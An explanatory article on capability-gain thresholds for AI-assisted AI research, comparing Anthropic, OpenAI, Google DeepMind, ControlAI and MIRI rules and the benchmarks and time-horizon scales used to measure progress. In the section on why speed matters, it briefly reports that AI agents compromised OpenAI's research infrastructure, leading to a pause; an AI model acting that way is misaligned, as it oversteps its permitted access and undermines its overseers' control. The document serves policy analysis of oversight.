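# Thresholds on capability gains attributable to AI research assistance

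## What a limit on AI-assisted gains is meant to do

A gain threshold is a rule about AI research assistance, which is any use of AI systems in building new AI models, from writing code to proposing and running experiments. The rule permits this assistance until the resulting capability gain passes a stated size. The developer must then stop, slow down or add safeguards, depending on the rule's wording.

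A threshold is meant to allow ordinary AI research assistance and restrict only assistance that changes the pace of progress. A government could instead leave all such assistance unregulated or ban it. People who fear that AI will speed up its own development find the first option too lax, and the second would take away tools that leading developers now use for most of their code. However, it is hard to tell ordinary assistance from the kind that changes the pace of progress, partly because of how companies make models.

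### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best level of its day. The government-backed *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of such a model into stages. First, staff collect text, images and other material, largely from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a form a model can learn from. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it has probably passed 10^26 for the largest runs.

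Post-training makes the result useful. Developers train the model further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. By early 2026, a growing share of the improvement in models came from this stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Developers then connect the model to tools and release it or keep it for internal use. The models from one such round form a model generation, though each company chooses how to number its generations.

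Developers check whether a new generation of AI systems is better than the last by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are imperfect measures because test questions leak into training data and inflate the scores, and because good results under controlled conditions often overstate how useful a system is in real work.

That account leaves out research and development, which Bengio and colleagues say accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending. Researchers have to work out how to train a model before the main training run starts. OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration* describes the steps: researchers design a possible improvement, write evaluations to show whether it works, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run.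 A failure at any of these steps can delay the whole cycle.

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets about two and a half times. Algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a training method gets from a given amount of compute, has improved by between two and six times a year, according to a 2024 estimate that Bengio and colleagues cite. For a gain threshold, this means that models would keep improving fairly quickly without any AI research assistance. It also means that nobody knows, to within a factor of two, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the input that better research most directly improves.

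### Where AI already does the work

OpenAI's September report also gives a picture of who, or what, now does the research. The company took a breakdown of AI research by Epoch AI, a research group, into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It then sorted the output of its coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps with little supervision. In January 2026 research and infrastructure code dominated. By August every category had grown, technical help and the monitoring of training runs especially, while high-level planning was still a tiny fraction. By mid-August the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. (An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which is a different thing from a day's worth of a researcher's results.)

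A November sequel, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gives newer figures, and EconoTimes summarized the main ones in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise can't be attributed to the agents' ability alone. The company still describes humans as central to AI development, Udinmwen reported in *AI agents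 ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026).

AI research assistance includes more than writing code. Developers use existing models to generate synthetic training data, and in distillation they train a "student" model directly on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". AI tools also help design hardware. A rule that covered only coding agents would miss these uses, which is one reason to define AI research assistance broadly.

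The activity figures don't measure how much AI assistance speeds up progress. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, the anonymous forum user Grendel1209 (2026) read OpenAI's November charts as showing that code per contributor had risen about eightfold while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. This is one person's reading of a graph, but it fits OpenAI's warning in September that as agents take over some tasks, those that are hard to automate become the bottleneck, and compute for experiments may become a tighter limit too.

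### Why the speed matters

The worry is a feedback loop in which better models help researchers build the next models sooner, and those models help even more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats it as plausible that automated research leads to a phase of accelerating growth. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

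In a pilot study described by Bengio and colleagues, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that, at some point in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Generalist forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Slow experiments may limit how much AI assistance can speed up research, because large experiments take a long time to produce results however quickly the code is written.

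Fast progress would be less of a problem if safety checks sped up equally, but there are reasons to doubt that they will. Automation may help capabilities research more than safety research, because a program can score whether a model solves more maths problems much more easily than whether it will behave well when it isn't being monitored. OpenAI wrote in September that it cannot assume progress in safety will keep pace. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while staff tightened the controls. A company gives up more progress in a two-week pause when research is moving faster, which makes the next pause harder to justify to its investors.

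Outsiders have even less information. In a forum discussion of the September report, also under the heading *Research acceleration*, a member of OpenAI's team wrote that they expect that, by default, only people inside a few companies will see AI improving AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

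### Why a ban is hard to defend

If the danger is a loop in which AIs improve other AIs, the obvious rule is to ban them from doing so. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposed this in its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path*. Its first phase consists of laws and institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and one of the phase's safety conditions is "No AIs improving other AIs".

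Soon after publication, a commenter objected that the condition wasn't worth having. The commenter argued that it would prevent few dangers the plan's other conditions didn't already cover, or would do so badly. A strict version would be too unpopular for any government to adopt, and any version mild enough to pass would be too weak to matter. The commenter preferred a less demanding plan that kept the other conditions and relied more on reacting to dangers as they appeared.

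The plan's authors replied that the condition was narrower than it looked because it applied only to "found systems", meaning AI systems found by mathematical optimisation rather than written by hand. They argued that this would exempt most harmless software, so the burden would be small. The commenter then asked whether the definition covers nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. The weights of these systems come from gradient descent, the standard optimisation method for training neural networks.

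The commenter is right on this point. The definition does exclude compilers and spreadsheets, which it would be silly to count as AIs improving AIs, but the language models that researchers rely on today are all found systems. Later readers had related complaints. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T (2025) went through the plan's six policies step by step, found vague definitions to correct, and judged that the policies on AI capabilities were not technically sound. Another commenter doubted that monitoring large data centres would do much to block improvements in algorithms.

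The ban would also be far more disruptive now than in 2024. AI wrote more than 80% of the production code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, according to the *Recursive R&D Atlas*, a website that tracks the automation of AI research. In OpenAI's November survey, keeping frontier coding agents was worth as much to the median respondent as 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. This is a loose measure, because the question was hypothetical and the respondents use the tools all day, but it suggests that a ban would set a laboratory back about as much as losing a third of its resources.

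Some of that loss would be in safety research. Google DeepMind's approach to overseeing very capable systems uses AI as well as human overseers. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will also work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A flat ban on AI research assistance would also apply to this work, unless someone wrote an exemption and enforced the distinction between safety research and capability research.

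The programmer Simon Willison suggested a halfway rule under which the company with the top-ranked model must not use it for frontier AI work, while everybody else may (Willison (2026)). This rule requires no measurement beyond a ranking, but the leader could still fall back on its second-best model. OpenAI observed a similar shift in August when it restricted experiments on its Astra model. Computing allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2% in a week, and increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. The parallel is loose because those chips were for training rather than for agents helping researchers, but it suggests that resources a rule shuts out of one project tend to move to another.

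### The rule in general form

A gain threshold gives up on sorting permitted tools from forbidden ones and looks at the effect. Write G for the gain in capability over some period, say a year or one model generation. AI research assistance is allowed while

$$G(\text{with AI}) - G(\text{without AI}) \le T$$

where T is the largest AI-assisted gain that the rule tolerates.

Suppose a developer's best model scores 150 on a capability index in January and its successor scores 162 in December, so G(with AI) is 12. If the successor would have reached 157 without AI, G(without AI) is 7. The difference is 5, which exceeds a threshold of 4, so the developer has broken the rule. If the successor would have reached 159 without AI, the difference is 3 and the developer has complied. Anyone with access to the models can check the score of 162, but nobody can check what the successor would have scored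 without AI, because that model does not exist.

The gain attributable to AI research assistance is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, with everything else as it would have been in that case. For example, a commuter who bought an electric bicycle now gets to work in 20 minutes. Without it, the commuter would have given up riding and caught the bus, which takes 25 minutes, so the electric bicycle saves five minutes. Comparing the trip with last year's 35-minute ride would put the saving at 15 minutes, but the city has since opened a cycle lane, and the ride on the old bicycle would now take 28. Comparing it with that 28-minute ride would also overstate the saving, because the commuter would no longer be riding.

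AI laboratories would make some of their progress without agents. Compute grows from year to year whether or not agents help, and a laboratory without agents would find other ways to do some of their work. For example, one OpenAI team used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, and stopped in 2026 after attendance had dwindled. Without agents, the team would presumably still be holding them.

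To apply a limit on AI-assisted gains, a regulator or company needs, among other things, a scale for measuring gains and a baseline rate of progress that counts as normal. The scale could be benchmark scores or effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's threshold, in Cotra's paraphrase, uses twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research.

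However, a baseline cannot simply stand in for G(without AI). If a developer triples its compute in the same year that it adopts agents, both changes will push progress above the old pace, but the rule is meant to limit only the gains from the agents. The rule therefore also needs an attribution method, an agreed way to decide how much of the excess came from AI.

Finally, the limit must specify when to judge the gain. Before a training run, the gain can only be forecast. It can be measured better afterwards, but by then the model exists, and its developer may already be using it to develop the next one.

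## How existing thresholds are worded

Anthropic's gain threshold is more detailed than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. It is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that Anthropic first published in September 2023 and has revised eight times since. The July 2026 text is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*.

### Anthropic's July 2026 wording

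Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. In principle this includes research on energy, robotics and weapons. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, because it finds this easier to judge and because accelerating it could quickly lead to the other dangers in its policy.

A company can cross the threshold in two ways. The first is substitution, where the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", the part of the threshold that concerns capability gains. It sets conditions on both the size of the gain and its cause.

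The size condition is met if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. Expectation alone is enough, so a forecast can trigger the rule before anyone builds a faster-improving model. Doubling means fitting two years of baseline progress into one, so a ninefold yearly improvement would have to become 81-fold.

Anthropic doesn't specify a unit for measuring aggregate capabilities. It also doesn't say whether it means the progress of its own models or of the best models anywhere. The two can differ a lot, because a company catching up with a rival improves faster than the frontier.

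The doubled rate has to beat two comparison rates. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The other is the fastest rate of extended progress it has observed without such contributions, where "extended" means over at least three model generations. Write r for the current or expected rate, c for the expected rate without AI and h for the fastest historical rate. The condition is then

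$$r \ge 2 \times \max(c, h)$$

Suppose a capability index rose 10 points a year in the best pre-AI period, and Anthropic estimates that it would now rise 6 points a year without AI. Progress of 13 points a year is more than double 6 but less than double 10, so it does not meet the condition. If a large expansion in computing power had raised the no-AI estimate to 14, meeting the condition would take 28 points a year.

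The three-generation minimum stops one exceptional release from permanently raising the threshold. However, companies decide what counts as a new generation, and Anthropic does not say when AI contributions became significant, which leaves some room to choose which years count as the historical period.

The second condition is that it must be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to headcount, compute or general productivity. Plausibility is a low standard of proof, and the condition gives no number for "substantially". The sentence that introduces the test uses a different standard, referring to acceleration for reasons that "likely" relate to automation.

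If c is a true counterfactual, with today's staff and chips but no AI assistance, then a rate of at least 2c already means that AI accounts for half or more of current progress, so the cause condition adds almost nothing. The cause condition matters only if c is a projection of the old trend, because extra chips or staff could then push progress past 2c without any help from AI. Anthropic's changelog refers to progress being faster than it would be "in the absence of advanced AI tools", which suggests the true counterfactual, but the policy itself doesn't specify which meaning applies.

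Finally, the doubling must be part of a trend whose continuation "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration". A one-off gain would not qualify. If agents cleared a backlog of engineering work and progress then settled at a new steady pace, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the threshold had not been crossed.

### How the wording got there

The earlier version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was more concrete. It included a level called AI R&D-5, which covered "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic would consider this level reached if it observed or projected the effective training compute of the world's most capable model growing as much in one year as it would in two years at the average rate between early 2018 and early 2024.

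Anthropic assumed that training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, and improvements after training threefold, the last being an informal estimate. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year. Fitting two years of that growth into one would mean a gain of 35 squared, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

An outsider could at least have tried to check that figure. But the detailed test did not require AI to have caused the acceleration, even though the headline referred to a model's ability to cause it. If a rival had bought an enormous number of chips and trained a model with 1,000 times the effective compute of the previous year's best, that would have met the test without any AI assistance.

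A lower level, AI R&D-4, applied to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this level, but added that ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole scheme with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new trigger was a judgement by the company that one of its models could "compress two years" of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, "into a single year". Anthropic kept the factor of two and the historical period from the old level but dropped effective compute and the 1,000-fold figure.

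Readers soon noticed that this phrase had two meanings. Anthropic explained in April that it could mean doubling the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. The second is much easier to reach. For example, if agents double researchers' productivity but the researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, the yearly gain might rise only from 10 index points to 14.

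Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defined its threshold in terms of capability progress and cautioned in a footnote that doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress. It also introduced the substitution test and the cause condition.

Version 3.1 also changed the baseline, which got less attention. It removed the fixed period of 2018 to 2024 and left only the comparison with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. Unlike a historical average, which is fixed once calculated, an expected rate depends on current staff, current chips and the estimator's judgement. Anthropic called the updates minor and mostly clarifications, but acknowledged in its changelog that this one involved some substantive changes.

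The July revision restored a comparison with historical progress as a second condition. Anthropic had been asked whether the threshold would be crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI. It decided that the threshold would not be crossed, because the slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel the speed-up from AI, so there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. The revision also made the threshold harder to cross by changing the final clause from "could lead" to "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration.

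The argument holds if the aim is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic says is the threshold's purpose. The threshold works less well as a limit on gains from AI assistance. A laboratory that used to gain 10 points a year might still gain 10, but only 2 without its agents. AI would then account for four-fifths of its progress, yet the laboratory would be far below the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and its three wordings in under five months support that assessment.

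### What follows when Anthropic crosses it

Crossing the threshold means that Anthropic's models count as "highly capable", which triggers safeguards and reporting. It does not oblige the company to stop or reduce its use of AI in research.

Anthropic's own plan for this stage includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development activities, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal attempts to break its safeguards. Anthropic also promises Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. If a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits information a reasonable outside safety researcher would need, at least one external reviewer must see the fuller version and comment publicly. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

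The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that neither users, malicious insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, because a developer that paused while others carried on might leave the world less safe.

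Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make the strong argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, it will delay until its precautions match theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with careless rivals, which is when a mandatory limit would matter most, though Anthropic remains free to pause voluntarily.

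This is looser than version 2.2, in which Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, though a footnote allowed it to lower the required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

### OpenAI's fivefold test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, High, when its impact matches what OpenAI would gain by assigning a strong mid-career research engineer to assist each of its researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024. This level measures the help researchers receive, so a laboratory could reach it without any change in how fast its models improve. The framework calls for tighter security once a model reaches High.

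OpenAI's upper level, Critical, is for fully automated AI research and has two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a model "causing a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of the shortened time.

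A generational step that takes four weeks at five times the speed would have taken about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, the laboratory would complete roughly three such steps, or about 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace, before anyone could confirm that the indicator had been met. If it means six, the laboratory would make two and a half years of progress. Anthropic's test requires a smaller multiple and can be based on a forecast, so in most circumstances it would trigger much sooner.

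The factors of five and two aren't exactly comparable, because their baselines differ. OpenAI's baseline is the pace of progress in 2024, so if growth in compute alone had since doubled that pace, AI assistance would need to supply only a further factor of 2.5. Only the word "causing" in OpenAI's threshold excludes the gain from compute, and OpenAI gives no method for deciding what share of an improvement a model caused.

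A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, attacks the lagging indicator as both too permissive and impossible to measure. It objects that OpenAI defines neither "generational improvement" nor "several months" and has no way to establish that two releases are equivalent steps. Its suggested replacement is a halt when the 50% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, passes two months. (This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.)

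The complaint about definitions is fair, because one example of a generation doesn't show whether a later pair of models is one generation apart or two. But the replacement is a different kind of rule. A time horizon measures a level of ability, so a laboratory would reach the limit at the same point whether its progress came from AI agents, new chips or a thousand new staff. The rule avoids the attribution problem only because it doesn't measure how much of the progress came from AI.

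OpenAI attaches a stronger consequence to its Critical level than Anthropic does to its threshold. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This goes beyond requiring safeguards and reports, but it doesn't ban AI research assistance, and OpenAI can end the halt by specifying the standard itself.

The cybersecurity part of the framework has the same halt clause, which was nearly tested in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company imposed its strictest security requirements on Astra work and allowed some training and evaluations that met them, but kept a significant number of other workloads and its largest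 planned reinforcement learning run on hold. By September it was preparing to release a model with these capabilities. This is one case in a different risk category, and OpenAI had only preliminary evidence at the time, but it suggests that in practice "halt" means a selective pause that lifts as each piece of work meets the new requirements.

These thresholds may soon change. In August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was already under way. OpenAI (2026) had still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May, and its September assessment of Astra stated the Critical cyber threshold in nearly the same words as Version 2. The fivefold test could change before OpenAI has to apply it.

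### Google DeepMind and rules with stricter consequences

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates acceleration from automation. In the February 2025 version, a model reached the acceleration level if people could use it, or had used it, to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The September 2025 version refers to historical rates and doesn't specify how large a speedup counts as substantial. The automation level applies to a model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. Reaching either level leads to recommendations for tighter security and, since September 2025, a safety review before large-scale internal use.

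In March 2025, Tom Davidson, who researches the automation of AI development, proposed a stricter rule. He would treat a threefold acceleration as the danger point and have developers pause at twofold to leave a margin. Anthropic's threshold is also twofold, but reaching it requires the company to give the public a fuller account of its risks, not to pause, so the multiple alone is a poor guide to a rule's strictness.

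An outright prohibition can require less measurement than a threshold. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* includes the condition that no AI may improve another, which applies to improvements of any size. An inspector would have to establish that an AI made the improvement, but not how much difference the AI made.

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, restricts research that advances AI capabilities, whether humans or AI agents do it. Nobody therefore has to determine how much of a gain came from AI. The rule is far broader than a gain threshold because it also stops ordinary human research, which a gain threshold is designed to allow. Someone still has to decide which research counts as advancing capabilities.

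The table compares the wordings. For Anthropic and OpenAI it leaves out the alternative tests based on replacing or surpassing human researchers.

| Text | Scale and size | Baseline | Attribution standard | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Effective compute of the world's best model, about 1,000-fold in a year | Average for 2018–2024, about 35-fold a year | None in the detailed test | Security against theft by states; a written safety case expected |
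| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | AI progress, no unit; two years' worth in one | 2018–2024 | A model "could" compress the progress | Safeguards and Risk Reports |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Aggregate capabilities, no unit; double the rate | Expected rate without significant AI contributions | Plausibly and substantially due to automation | Safeguards and Risk Reports |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Aggregate capabilities, no unit; double the rate | The higher of the expected no-AI rate and the fastest observed over three or more generations | Plausibly and substantially due to automation, with further acceleration likely | Safeguards, Risk Reports and, in some cases, external review; delay in two competitive situations |
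| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Help equal to a mid-career engineer for every researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | The model's "impact" | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | A generational improvement in a fifth of the time, for several months | Pace of progress in 2024 | The model is "causing" the improvement | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level (September 2025) | AI progress, no unit; "substantially" faster | Historical rates | Faster progress results from use of the model | Tighter security and a safety review |
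| ControlAI, *A Narrow Path* (2024) | None | None | An AI did the improving | Prohibition |
| MIRI, draft treaty | None | None | None | Restrictions on capability research by anyone |

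## Choosing the scale on which a jump is measured

Anthropic's threshold does not specify a unit of capability, so "a large jump" has no definite size. Two models can be far apart on one scale and nearly level on another. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 in September, and ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, scored both on three generations of its benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* puts GPT-6 ahead by 1 point on ARC-AGI-1, 2.5 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 92 points on ARC-AGI-3.

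A regulator could measure jumps on a single benchmark, on an index that combines many benchmarks, or by the length of the tasks that models can complete.

### Single benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on turn-based games without telling them the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, frontier models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% on 9 July, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% on 2 September. By November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models above 97%.

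ARC-AGI-3 is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. ARC-AGI-3 did so in only about six months. On its scale, AI made almost no progress in the spring, rapid progress in the summer and almost none in the autumn, when GPT-6.2 beat GPT-6 by 0.05 points.

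This happens because a benchmark distinguishes best between models whose ability is close to its difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off test designers face. Questions of similar difficulty make a test very sensitive within a narrow range. Varying the difficulty widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

The significance of a ten-point gain also depends on the starting score. A model that improves from 45% to 55% still fails nearly half the questions, but one that improves from 88% to 98% has eliminated five-sixths of its failures. Which gain matters more depends on the job. The forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* contrasts autopilots, where perhaps only the last fraction of a percent matters, with scientific research, where even a low rate of breakthroughs could be transformative.

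The size of a jump also depends on the test setup. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 in July. If GPT-5.6's 7.78% came from the standard setup, the jump is 55 points when both models use that setup, rather than 92. A rule would therefore have to specify the setup as well as the benchmark.

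### A capability index

A capability index is a single score for a model's ability, fitted from its results on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so it can keep rising after some have saturated. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

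$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

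The formula also converts benchmark points into index points. On ARC-AGI, going from 45% to 55% takes about 2 index points, while going from 88% to 98% takes about 9.

Epoch AI uses a statistical procedure to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit a whole table of benchmark results. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but the procedure can use overlaps to compare them. If an old and a middling model were given the same easy test, and the middling model and a new one were given the same hard test, it can place all three on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting a rapid acceleration among the method's uses.

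The units of Epoch AI's capability scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that each update refits all the data together, so new benchmarks can also change the scores of old models that no one has retested. Suppose a rule allows a gain of 12 points a year and a developer's new model scores 11 points above last year's. If Epoch AI then adds several hard benchmarks and the gap becomes 13, the developer has broken the rule though neither model has changed. A regulator could freeze the index to prevent this, but a frozen set of benchmarks eventually saturates. Recalculating the baseline rate and the current rate together from each new version would be better.

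The choice of benchmarks matters as well. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilt the index with a larger set, dropped eight benchmarks that humans find easy, and got different values. Anthropic has an internal version, which probably gives more weight to coding and agentic tasks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

### Task length

METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, has a more intuitive unit: human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to their successes and failures:

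$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how to derive the horizon for any other success rate. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete half of two-hour tasks, a third of four-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

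The horizon has grown exponentially, so people usually quote its doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a 2026 update, puts the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about four months, or eightfold growth a year.

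Estimates for the most capable models are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the faster pace. Cotra explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that researchers often had to guess how long people would need for them, and that the model could already do most of the other tasks.

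In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. In November, METR published a further update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

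### One upgrade measured in two ways

The size of the jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 depends on the scale used. METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, the gain of 426 is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. Measured in doublings, the gain is about 1.3, whereas going from a one-minute horizon to 293 minutes takes about 8.2.

The same upgrade looks modest on METR's raw score, which is the share of its tasks that a model completes. According to the essay on y-axes, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points of raw score. Going from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, or about 8 points. Both measures are calculated from the same test runs.

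A regulator could not safely conclude from Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that the pace of progress had doubled. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated time horizon was 1.3 doublings longer. At the normal rate of one doubling every four months, that gain would take about five months, so progress appears to have been twice as fast. But if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, it was only slightly longer than the 4.9 hours estimated for Opus 4.5.

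### Whether any scale has equal intervals

"Twice the progress" compares two gains, so it requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement. Temperature scales have this property. If a kettle warms by 10°C in one minute and 20°C in the next, it warms twice as fast in the second minute, and converting to Fahrenheit does not change the ratio.

Raw benchmark scores are a poor scale because a gain of a given number of points means something different near the ceiling than in the middle. Measuring task length in hours is no better. Suppose a horizon grows from 1 hour to 4 in one year and from 4 hours to 16 in the next. The yearly gain quadruples from 3 hours to 12, even though the horizon doubles twice in each year. Any steady exponential trend would eventually qualify as a "doubled rate of progress" under a rule that counted hours, so a rule based on horizons should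 count doublings.

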